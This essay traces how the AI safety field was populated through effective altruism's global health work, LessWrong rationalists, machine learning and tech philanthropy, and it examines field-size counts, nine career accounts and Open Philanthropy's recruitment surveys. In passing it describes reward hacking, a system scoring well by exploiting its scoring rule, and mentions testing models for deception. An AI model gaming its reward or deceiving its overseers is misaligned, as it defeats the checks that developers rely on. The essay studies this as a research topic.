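# Where AI Safety Researchers Came From: Global Health Charity, Rationalist Forums, Machine Learning and Tech Wealth

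## The four routes into AI safety and the dispute about them

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Some people in the field try to make a model pursue the goals its developers intended (alignment), look inside it to learn how it reaches its answers (interpretability), or test it for dangerous abilities (evaluation). Others work on laws, standards and company policy. People disagree about how broad the field is. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that a narrow reading, which covers only catastrophic and existential harms (disasters on the scale of human extinction), is as old as the phrase itself, but argues against drawing a sharp line between those harms and others.

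AI safety is a small field. Participants in a forum discussion titled *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* guessed that it had between the high hundreds and the low thousands of people at about the time governments began hiring for it. Early recruiting can strongly shape a field of that size, and four sources could be credited with it: evidence-based global health charity, the "rationalist" community around the web forum LessWrong, machine-learning research, and money made in technology companies and cryptocurrency.

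### The organisations and communities

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism (EA), writes in *Effective Altruism* that the movement's leaders define it as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer. EA's main causes are global health, animal welfare and existential risk.

Most of the dates below come from *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman 2023), a critical study by a doctoral student at Antwerp that analysed 4,836 documents put online by the movement and its affiliates. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in New York in 2007 to find the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. That year Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, announced Giving What We Can on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Ord and MacAskill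 relaunched it in 2009, and its members pledged at least a tenth of their income to the organisations that could best use it to fight poverty in developing countries. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, a careers service named after the number of hours in a working life. It first became known for telling graduates to earn a lot and give it away. AI has been at or near the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016.

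LessWrong is a forum about how to reason well that grew up around a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. Its regulars are usually called rationalists. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research organisation originally named the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI has worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human machines for longer than almost anyone.

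Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It started in 2011 as a project inside GiveWell and gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

### A short chronology

The worry is older than all of these groups. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might dominate the people who built them. But for decades almost nobody worked on it full time. In the early 2000s only a handful of people did, at Yudkowsky's institute and, a little later, at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran at Oxford. A larger crowd around them argued on blogs and mailing lists.

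The charity evaluators arrived in 2007, and the two groups were soon talking. Gleiberman finds people from GiveWell and Giving What We Can in discussion on GiveWell's blog, Felicifia and LessWrong. In February 2012 Ord, MacAskill and two others set up the Centre for Effective Altruism as an umbrella organisation for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. That November MacAskill (2012) made the case for both organisations to LessWrong's readers in *Giving what we can, 80,000 hours, and meta-charity*. Ideas also passed from the rationalists to the charity evaluators. A post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2014) broadly accepted that most of a donor's impact may come through effects on future generations. The writer said this view had raised his interest in global catastrophic risks, and that without it he would probably have favoured aid to the poor.

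Machine-learning researchers gave the subject a technical form in 2016 with a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats it as the paper that turned a philosophical concern into a research agenda. It set out five problems:

- negative side effects, where a system damages things its goal does not mention;
- reward hacking, where it scores well by exploiting the scoring rule;
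- scalable oversight, or how to supervise work that people lack the time to check;
- safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial without a disastrous error;
- distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training.

An engineer could work on any of these without an opinion about human extinction.

The field grew after 2022. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave it large sums and then went bankrupt, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and governments took an interest. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that AI safety now had its own institutions and momentum, and that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. Newcomers can now enter the field without joining the older communities. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, directs them to open problems, mentoring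 programmes, and funders such as Coefficient Giving and the British government's AI Security Institute.

### Four accounts of where the field came from

People inside effective altruism have long said that global health work brings people into the movement. Gleiberman quotes MacAskill writing in 2012 that new members tend to begin with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk, and are often convinced. Cotton-Barratt (2022) offers an explanation in *Global health is important for the epistemic foundations of EA*. The movement's central claim, that some ways of doing good are far better than others, isn't obvious, but people can check it in global health because the field has good measures of success. Reasonable-looking health interventions differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of about ten thousand. Someone who accepts this about health may then ask whether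 whole causes differ as much.

Lukas Gloor, commenting on that post, noted that Peter Singer had published the moral argument for giving to the distant poor decades earlier, yet no movement formed until about 2010. Gloor credits GiveWell with the change, because it gave students something they could do at once and succeed at, which led them to think of themselves as people who act. Another commenter, Oliver Balfour, read Singer at university and doubts that a lasting commitment to donate would have followed without Giving What We Can. Balfour was at first sceptical of arguments about the far future but later came to accept them. This fits the pattern the account predicts, but it is one person's experience, posted on a forum whose readers are the people who stayed in the movement.

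Defenders and critics agree that people moved from poverty work to AI, but disagree about whether they were honestly persuaded. Gleiberman, a critic, argues that poverty work gave the movement its credibility and its recruits, and that the leadership then led some of those recruits to AI through what she calls a funnel. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* draws on her work and is blunter.

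The rationalist account starts from the fact that people were working on AI risk before effective altruism existed. The best evidence is again Gleiberman's study, which supports both sides of the dispute. She argues that AI risk was central to effective altruism from the beginning, inherited from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to transcend human limits. In 2002, five years before GiveWell existed, Yudkowsky's institute was among those arguing that their cause saved the most lives per dollar donated. Ord was collaborating with Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can. On this reading, effective altruism gave an existing programme respectability, members and funds.

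Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in these circles and now criticises them, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that AI safety emerged directly from them. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group the circles' ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats their charge that these ideologies trace back to eugenics.

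The argument addresses who thought of the problem first, but not how the people now working on it came to the field. The founders of Giving What We Can may well have been interested in AI all along, while most of the students who signed its pledge were not. In that case, the rationalist account would be right about the founders and the global health account would be right about the recruits. "Rationalist" is also a loose label here, since Bostrom was an Oxford academic and Gleiberman's own word for the shared programme is "transhumanist".

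Other writers treat AI safety as a branch of machine learning and engineering, with a longer and more ordinary history. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces it to technology ethics and safety engineering and dates its formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems to practical use. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) compares it to the safety of aircraft and medicines, and objects that tying the field to existential risk may exclude researchers who came to safety from other directions. If this view is right, the charities and forums were early but not necessary, because capable models would have led people to become safety researchers anyway, much as aircraft led people to become safety engineers.

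However, *Studying People to Study AI* traces the roots of early alignment work to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk. For years, much of the technical work was also done outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and dropped academia's habits, including some of its strengths. Researchers in an ordinary branch of machine learning would have had less need to build a separate ecosystem.

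The remaining account is about money. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who has studied the field, said on Overthink's *Episode 101* that AI safety would not have reached public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from the philanthropies around it. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that the money draws scientists and policy people towards a particular set of beliefs, and estimated spending on congressional fellowships alone at $10 million a year. Salaries and grants certainly give people a reason to enter a field. But Moskovitz and Tuna's money reached AI safety through an organisation that grew out of GiveWell, and Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, so some of the influence credited to technology wealth may belong to the people who persuaded or advised the donors.

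### How the communities merged

The best-known academic study of the field, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), puts less weight on which group came first. Ahmed wrote it with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, colleagues from Princeton. According to Princeton CITP's summary for a seminar, they argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

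They looked at four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research itself, and prize competitions. Each contributes to the others. A student reads the forums and a small canon of books, finds a job through 80,000 Hours' listings, and posts research back to the forums, where others build on it quickly and without peer review. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the study's account of close networks, shared jargon, reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike.

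This is good evidence that the routes overlap. A person might read LessWrong at seventeen, sign the Giving What We Can pledge at twenty, take a doctorate in machine learning and then live on a grant from Open Philanthropy, and so could be an example of all four routes. But the overlap is far from complete. *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* reports that only a quarter of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey called themselves effective altruists.

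The study is weaker evidence about proportions. Ahmed said on Overthink that the team began its search for people who do AI safety work with the grants of Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. A search that starts from an effective altruist's foundation will tend to find effective altruists, but this one also found other people. Ahmed told Hendrix that some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to buy a term free of teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Others liked the community but did not share all its ideas.

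### What turns on the answer

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hundred people now in AI safety first became interested in doing good through GiveWell, and that sixty of them would have reached the field anyway through LessWrong or a machine-learning degree. GiveWell then recruited forty. Anyone who thinks AI safety is important should count those forty careers as a benefit of global health work, in addition to the lives that the charities save. The other sixty careers are not a benefit of that kind, because GiveWell at most brought those people into the field sooner or better prepared.

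It also matters what gets credit for the forty. Responding to Cotton-Barratt, the commenter David Reinstein was uneasy that people so often defend global health spending by its side effects, such as good optics and good feedback, rather than by the good it does. Cotton-Barratt replied that the post defended talking about global health when explaining effective altruism, and was not really a defence of funding it. GiveWell's published research may draw in students even if another million dollars' worth of bed nets draws in nobody. In that case, the recruits are a reason for the research and the publicity, but not for the additional donation.

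Recruiters face a similar question. In a July 2022 memo, *EA and longtermism not a crux for saving the world*, Claire Zabel urged people working on existential risk to recruit with ideas about existential risk and transformative technology, and to rely less on effective altruism. This approach loses little if most people who came through global health were already inclined towards AI. If they were not, a field that recruits only on AI will miss people like Balfour, who was sceptical of such arguments at first and came for something else. MacAskill also reports that others have argued to him that people with an effective altruist mindset tend to accomplish much more in AI safety than those without it, though he concedes that many of the supporting examples are too sensitive to publish. If they are right, a head count of recruits would understate what the global health route contributed.

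## Deciding who counts and what passing through a route means

The share of AI safety workers who came through global health depends on who counts as an AI safety worker and what counts as coming through global health. Reasonable definitions differ so much that the share can be zero or one hundred per cent for the same nine careers.

### Who is in the field

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as one person. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, mostly policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical research.

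The method starts with organisations. McAleese listed 70 that do technical work, 67 of them still active, and 49 that do non-technical work. The technical list includes company teams, charities, a government institute and the research groups of individual professors. For each entry, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many full-time staff worked on safety. He guessed 50 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. His guesses for active organisations total 604 technical and 500 non-technical staff.

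Readers were surprised that the company figures were so small, and one thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had based his estimates partly on the companies' research agendas and outputs, and might have guessed too low.

The count rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years partly because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list left out. McAleese also changed his estimates for earlier years by giving each organisation its present staff in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear from 2010. The newer model gives about 50 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015. A reader who was around then would have guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high. Another reader noticed that the revisions always go up, and inferred that the current technical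 count of 600 might be too low by 50 to 100%, which would make the actual number 900 to 1,200.

A list of organisations misses people who do the work somewhere else. A professor of machine learning may study how to make models robust without calling it AI safety, and an engineer at a large company may spend one day a week on safety. McAleese concedes that such part-time contributors could be numerous. He also built the list with data from Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with AI safety researchers. Such a list will tend to contain organisations the existing community knows about, so it is most likely to miss people with no tie to that community.

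The choice of whom to count can change the share of researchers who came through each route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the 1,100, or 220 people, came through global health. Suppose also that another 1,100 people do safety research in ordinary university departments and product teams, and that one in twenty of them, or 55, came that way. Counting both groups lowers the global health share from 20% to 12.5% (275 of 2,200), a fall of more than a third.

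The list can also include too many people. It counts 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that studies AI broadly. In the comments on the earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), five seemed a good conservative estimate for the centre, since many of its fellows worked mainly elsewhere. Most of the difference probably comes from what was counted as AI safety rather than from hiring.

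According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, more than 7,000 people have taken courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded in 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field were 1,100 people, as McAleese estimates, BlueDot's former students would make up about nine tenths of it, which is hard to believe. Either the field is a good deal larger or BlueDot's figure includes jobs that McAleese would leave out.

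Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Extrapolating from McAleese's fitted growth rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, gives a total of nearly 1,400. Training programme numbers suggest faster growth. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. Their combined number is twice McAleese's total for 2025, though many fellows may not stay in the field, and some may attend more than one programme.

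McAleese's figure is safest to use as a count of people at organisations known for AI safety. Even then, it includes only some of the people who recruit, train or fund others. The list includes MATS, Constellation and Open Philanthropy, but not 80,000 Hours, BlueDot or the Centre for Effective Altruism.

### Four meanings of "came through"

Someone might have come through a route in any of these senses:

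- First contact: the route is where the person first met the ideas that later led to AI safety work.
- Decisive influence: the person names something from the route among the most important influences on their career, whether or not it came first.
- Earlier work or donations: before turning to AI, the person worked in the route's own cause or gave money to it. For global health, this means a job at a poverty charity, say, or donations to the charities that GiveWell recommends.
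- Institutional descent: an organisation that grew out of the route trained, advised or paid the person. For global health, these organisations include Coefficient Giving, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours.

Each test has its own problems. Classifying people by first contact gives full credit to a book that someone read at fifteen and forgot. Classifying them by decisive influence depends on what they remember and on how many answers the questionnaire allows. One person can also count under several routes, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

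Requiring earlier work or donations is the most demanding test, because it relies on what people did rather than what they remember feeling. But it misses students, who have little money and no career yet, and a great deal of recruiting happened at universities. It can also include the wrong people, such as someone who was already worried about AI in 2009 and gave to malaria charities in the meantime.

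Institutional descent is the easiest test to apply because employers and grants are often on public record. It is also the furthest from what most people mean by a route into the field, since a person can be paid by Coefficient Giving without ever having thought about global health.

### Nine careers under the four tests

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) contains nine accounts of how people came to work on AI safety. Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote his own account. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarised the other eight, and each summary comes with the person's own words about what mattered most.

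Aric Floyd has the clearest link to global health. In his late teens he searched online for the most effective charities and found GiveWell. He discovered the wider effective altruism community only in 2020, when a friend came across an online student summit run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2022 he went to Icecone, a workshop about AI risk, which persuaded him that AI safety was important. 80,000 Hours later hired him to present its videos. But Floyd leaves GiveWell out when he lists what mattered most, naming instead Icecone and the people in the movement who approached him personally, including MacAskill.

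Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university while looking up careers online, then read *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, which relies heavily on examples from global health. At Oxford, Brewer joined the effective altruism group, made friends there who cared about AI safety, and argued with them until the subject became interesting. Brewer guesses that having such people around sped this up by "like six months or something", and gives a lot of credit to a later fellowship in AI governance.

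Marius Hobbhahn's path has no visible connection to global health. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. He then did a master's degree and a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and in 2023 founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Anyone coding his CV would probably misclassify him as a machine-learning researcher who moved into safety.

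Ryan Kidd read LessWrong at school, along with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction about clear thinking. Neither convinced him that human-level AI was near. He came back to that idea around 2020 through effective altruism, while helping to run the movement's group at the University of Queensland. He moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI. Among his influences, he ranks the university group first, *The Precipice* (Ord's book on existential risk) second, and the Harry Potter story fourth. Classifying him by first contact would therefore make him a rationalist, even though he ranks effective altruism as the stronger influence.

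The table codes all nine only for the global health route. "Possibly" means the account points to effective altruism, or to an interest in charity, without showing that global health led the person to AI safety. "Indirectly" means the person trained at, worked for or founded something that Coefficient Giving has funded.

| Person and workplace | First contact | Decisive influence | Earlier work or donations | Institutional descent |
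|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | No: Harry Potter story, LessWrong | Possibly: Cambridge effective altruism group, 80,000 Hours | None mentioned | Yes: advice from 80,000 Hours |
| Max Nadeau, Coefficient Giving | No: own thinking at school | No: a workshop, Harvard's AI safety community | None mentioned | Yes: job at Coefficient Giving |
| Rachel Weinberg, AI Futures Project | Possibly: effective altruism, through friends | Possibly: the same friends | None mentioned | Indirectly: The Curve, a conference she founded |
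| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | No: *Superintelligence* | No: early contacts, personal grants, MATS | None mentioned | Yes: grant from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Adam Kaufman, Redwood Research | No: own thinking when young | No: Harvard's AI safety group, Redwood | None mentioned | Indirectly: MATS |
| Gabriel Wu, OpenAI | No: *The Precipice* | No: Harvard's AI safety group, Constellation | None mentioned | Indirectly: Constellation |
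| Catherine Brewer, Coefficient Giving | Possibly: 80,000 Hours | Possibly: friends from Oxford's effective altruism group | None mentioned | Yes: job at Coefficient Giving |
| Aric Floyd, 80,000 Hours | Yes: GiveWell | Possibly: MacAskill, Stanford organisers | Possibly: was looking for charities | Yes: job at 80,000 Hours |
| Ryan Kidd, MATS | No: Harry Potter story, LessWrong | Possibly: Queensland effective altruism group | None mentioned | Indirectly: MATS |
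| Clear cases | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| With doubtful or indirect cases | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Some of these codings are debatable. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid Hobbhahn to start safety research, counts because it began at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Wu's first contact was a book by the founder of Giving What We Can, but he gets a "no" because the book is about existential risk. A coder who classified books by author instead of subject would give him a "yes".

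The largest disagreement is about decisive influence. Nobody in the group names GiveWell, a poverty charity or Singer's writing among the things that mattered most, but five people name effective altruism or people they met through it. Someone who thinks global health made effective altruism possible may want to count all five, while someone who agrees with Gleiberman that AI was central to the movement from the start will count none. The accounts can't settle this because they seldom include what a group was discussing when the person joined. Weinberg's friends, for example, may have talked to her about malaria or about AI.

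The definition of the field also matters here. 80,000 Hours is not on McAleese's list, so Floyd is not in McAleese's count. Floyd is the only one of the nine whose first contact clearly came through global health, so excluding him leaves none in eight.

These nine people can't show us what share of researchers came through each route. Bergal says that she "to some extent cherry-picked" them, choosing people who had started within the last five years and were already doing work that others could see was valuable. Her post argues for more field-building, so it's unsurprising that workshops, fellowships and student groups come off well. The nine include nobody from the field's first two decades and nobody who simply moved over from a machine-learning job. The blanks under donations are also weak evidence, because Bergal asked people how they came to their work, and they could easily have answered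 without mentioning a pledge to charity.

### Why 80,000 Hours and university groups are hard to code

80,000 Hours began with global health. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, an account of how the organisation's priorities changed, Todd recalls that Ord showed him data on the cost-effectiveness of health treatments, which eventually led him to found 80,000 Hours. The best treatments did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. The original analysis contained errors that exaggerated the top result, but the best treatments stayed well ahead after the corrections. Many people at 80,000 Hours began giving at least a tenth of their income to global health charities.

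They then looked for problems where a person could do even more good. They considered factory farming and future generations, and were writing about catastrophic pandemics by 2014. In 2016, the year an AI system mastered the board game Go, they put AI at the top of their list.

Nine years later, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced on 20 March 2025 that the organisation would put its active effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn roughly the range of tasks that people can. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) explains that the organisation would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and set a much higher bar for new material on other subjects. It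 would keep its old articles online and go on listing some jobs outside AI. Its career advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in AI.

What "I found 80,000 Hours" means depends on the year. In 2012 it suggests an interest in global poverty. In 2018 the site ranked AI first but still covered other causes at length. Since March 2025 the phrase mostly means AI. Nanda spoke to an adviser there in the second year of a degree he finished in 2020, so the call was probably in 2018 or 2019. He had already heard of AI safety and thought it "kind of weird and vague", and the call put him in touch with people who worked on it. His account is good evidence that 80,000 Hours moved him towards AI, but not that global health did.

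Dates alone don't always show which route someone took, though. Todd still presents the case in its original order, starting with the world's poorest people and the best health treatments, then moving through animals, future generations and pandemics before reaching AI. Whether someone who reads it today came through global health depends on whether the early steps persuaded them or they skipped to the end.

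University groups changed in a similar way, but at different speeds, because students run them. The effective altruism groups that spread through universities covered several causes, and a student might spend the first weeks of an introductory course on cost-effectiveness and global health before reaching existential risk.

AI safety then got its own course in January 2021, when Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote the first version of a reading-group curriculum called AGI Safety Fundamentals. By the following year, according to *AI safety university groups* (2022), there were more than 80 effective altruism groups at universities, and 16 groups were running substantial AI safety activities. A November update raised the number running such activities to about 30. Most of the 16 were effective altruism groups, so in 2022 a student could join one and study only AI. According to the post,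 the AI reading groups also drew in many students whom general effective altruism outreach would not have reached. Those students passed through an effective altruism group but not through global health.

Separate AI safety groups came next. *AI safety university organizing*, a guide based on the views of organisers at 13 of them, puts the total at about 70, up from almost none a few years earlier. Many had split off from effective altruism groups. The organisers disagreed about how far to distance themselves from the movement. Some feared that its reputation would put students off, while others valued the motivation and the shared organisers. In a vote on whether joint social events with the campus effective altruism club were fine, about nine said no and three or four said yes.

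In 2025, Open Philanthropy passed most of its funding for AI safety groups to Kairos. It had already handed its funding of effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the two kinds of group were now funded separately. But the programme through which Kairos supports AI safety groups started inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. A student who joins an AI safety group today may never hear about GiveWell and would still count under institutional descent.

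Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people now doing important AI safety work came in through effective altruism, and that newcomers are now more likely to encounter AI safety directly. If she's right, a single figure for the share of the field that came through effective altruism will hide a large difference between people who entered in 2015 and people who entered in 2025. To classify someone's route well, a researcher would need to know the year, the kind of group, and what the person read or discussed there. Most questionnaires record only a name such as "80,000 Hours" or "university group", which were the two most common answers in the 2023 survey that Bergal reports alongside the nine accounts.

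## Reading the surveys of people already in the field

Open Philanthropy asked a few hundred people in 2020, and again in 2023, how they had come to work on catastrophic risks. It wanted to know what its grants had achieved, and it chose the respondents itself, having funded many of the programmes it asked about. The answers are useful for comparing routes within its own network, but much less useful for estimating how many people entered the field from outside it.

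### Who answered in 2020

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to fill in a questionnaire, and 217 of them did. It offered each person $200, or a donation of that size, for what was probably about three hours of work. Because about 90% responded, refusals can't have distorted the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have.

Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and other fields to recommend people. It was mainly looking for those who:

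- did, or were interested in, "longtermist priority work", which in practice meant whatever its own longtermist staff considered important;
- had careers that seemed likely to do a great deal of good;
- had come to the advisers' attention, or risen in their estimation, since the middle of 2017;
- knew the ideas of effective altruism and its neighbours well enough, or had close enough ties to someone in the community, that the questionnaire wouldn't seem strange.

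To apply the second condition, advisers imagined that someone was about to be magically barred from the field for life, and asked themselves whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it.

The last condition matters most for the dispute about routes. A machine-learning professor who took up safety without meeting any effective altruists or rationalists would not normally have been invited, so the survey can't measure the size of the machine-learning route. The third condition leaves out many people who were already well known before 2017, including the early figures the rationalist account is mostly about. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that it probably missed many people doing valuable work. It also noticed that invitees on the edge of its social network may have been less likely to reply, which would tilt the sample further towards insiders.

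Many of the 217 respondents to *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Eli Rose, 2021) were not in AI safety. Rose sorted them by the work they seemed likely to pursue, including technical AI work, AI policy, community-building and research on global priorities, and a large group had no clear plans. Of all respondents, 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68% had studied a science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject. They were much more engaged with effective altruism than people who answered the movement's own open survey. The results on influences combine all respondents, so they describe a wider group than AI safety researchers.

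In many of those results, respondents also count in proportion to the expected value of their careers, as estimated by Open Philanthropy's advisers. This makes sense for a funder that cares about total impact. The weighting usually made only a moderate difference, but it raised OpenAI's score a lot, because OpenAI employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. The unweighted figures are better for judging how many people came by each route.

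### How they first met the ideas

Open Philanthropy asked respondents how they had first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", which it defined broadly enough to include longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks, and rationalist thinking about how to improve the world. Rose read the answers and tagged each one by source. Most got one tag, but about 15% got two or three, either because the respondent had met several sources independently at around the same time or because it wasn't clear which came first.

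This differs slightly from the first-contact test. Someone who found GiveWell in 2012 and read Bostrom in 2016 would count under GiveWell, even if only Bostrom had interested them in AI. A machine-learning course would not count as a first contact, because it doesn't teach the kind of ideas the question covered.

The tagging rules matter too, especially for Singer. Open Philanthropy explains that a number of respondents had read *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer's essay on the duty to help the distant poor, or *Animal Liberation*, and then discovered effective altruism independently. Rose did not tag them under Singer, because the tag was only for people who came in through work of his that mentions effective altruism, such as his TED talk. If Singer's earlier writing on poverty belongs to the global health route, as it should, the tag misses some people who came that way. It may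 also include a few who were mainly interested in animals.

The tag for 80,000 Hours covers only its website. Four people said they found the site by searching for something like "careers with impact", and two heard of it from a friend. Many didn't say how they found it, so the answer "the 80,000 Hours website" may leave out an earlier step.

Personal contact was the most common way respondents first encountered the field. Rose used this tag only when a friend, partner or relative was central to the experience. If a friend casually recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the person then spent months on LessWrong, Rose credited the story. A personal relationship played some part for 79 of the 217 respondents, or 36%. The narrower tag's share was about ten percentage points lower, or roughly a quarter. No individual had introduced more than two respondents.

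This makes it hard to use the first contacts to estimate what share of people came by each route. The friend might have been a GiveWell donor, a LessWrong regular or a computer scientist, so for about a quarter of the sample, the tag records how people encountered the ideas without identifying which ideas they were.

The smaller categories are easier to interpret but contain very few people. School and university classes introduced about 4% of respondents, or roughly nine people. Nearly all were philosophy classes, and two people had taken Singer's at Princeton. Classes introduced more people than either Bostrom's work or Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that many rationalists read. Giving What We Can introduced about twice as many as Wait But Why, a popular blog with long posts on superintelligence and choosing a career. LessWrong and the Harry Potter story were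 somewhat more common first contacts here than in the wider effective altruism survey of the same year.

A commenter calculated that the 95% confidence interval for classes runs from 2.1% to 7.7%. Categories this small could easily change rank in another sample, so their order means little.

Rose also noticed that 13 of the 217 (6%) had come across two groups of ideas separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later discovered they were connected. The pair was usually effective altruism and either rationality or Bostrom. The questionnaire had no direct question about this, and Rose guesses the real figure is much higher. Crediting only the first source for these people would be fairly arbitrary, since the other might have been enough.

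The dates give the global health account some support. The median year of first contact was 2015, when the typical respondent was about 20. 80,000 Hours didn't put AI at the top of its list until 2016, so many of those who met effective altruism by 2015 probably met a movement that talked a lot about poverty. But the survey's definition also covers people who started with LessWrong or Bostrom, and the median doesn't show how many did.

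### What they thought had mattered most

Open Philanthropy asked respondents to think of anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and then to pick the four factors that had mattered most. Later they rated a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms, and chose the three that had helped them most.

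Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four measures:

- how often people put something among their four most important factors;
- how many people mentioned it at all in their unprompted answers;
- its total score from the ratings, where "helped a lot" was worth 10 points, "helped" 3 and "slightly helped" 1, with matching negative scores for harm;
- how often people chose it as one of their top three from the list.

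The first two measures come from unprompted answers, while the other two come from people who had just read a list of things that might have influenced them. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second on the prompted measures but thirteenth or fifteenth on the unprompted ones. Local and student effective altruism groups fell from first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on the unprompted measures to fourth or seventh on the prompted ones.

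Open Philanthropy's high score may partly reflect grants it had made to other organisations on the list. It also knew who had given each answer, and Rose recommends mostly ignoring its ranking. Respondents were also somewhat inconsistent. Of the 50 Rose looked at closely, about a fifth had named an organisation, work or platform among their top factors, then preferred a different one when choosing from the list. Rose suspects that a prompt can lead people to answer whether they like an organisation instead of whether it helped them, though it may also remind them of something they had forgotten.

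According to Rose, seven influences did well across several measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. OpenAI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, formed a second tier because their results depended more on the measure.

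Bostrom's work was in the first tier of influences on the group as a whole, though it was the first contact for fewer people than school and university classes were. Many people must have read him after meeting related ideas elsewhere, so a count of first contacts would greatly understate his influence.

Singer is the only one of the seven with a fairly direct link to global poverty. 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the groups covered several causes, while the other three focused mainly on existential risk or AI. GiveWell is in neither tier, but its absence doesn't show how it scored, because Open Philanthropy published only the top ten on each measure. Open Philanthropy worried that readers would take low scores as stronger criticism than the evidence justified.

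Few respondents named even the leading influences when they had to think of them unaided. The Centre for Effective Altruism came third in the unweighted count of top factors, but fewer than 16 people, or less than 8%, named it. Of the 867 factors that respondents listed, only about 38% were specific people or items of the kind on the list. Adding vaguer answers such as "the EA community" brings the share clearly connected to effective altruism and its neighbours to between 45 and 50%. The rest included a supportive family and an open mind.

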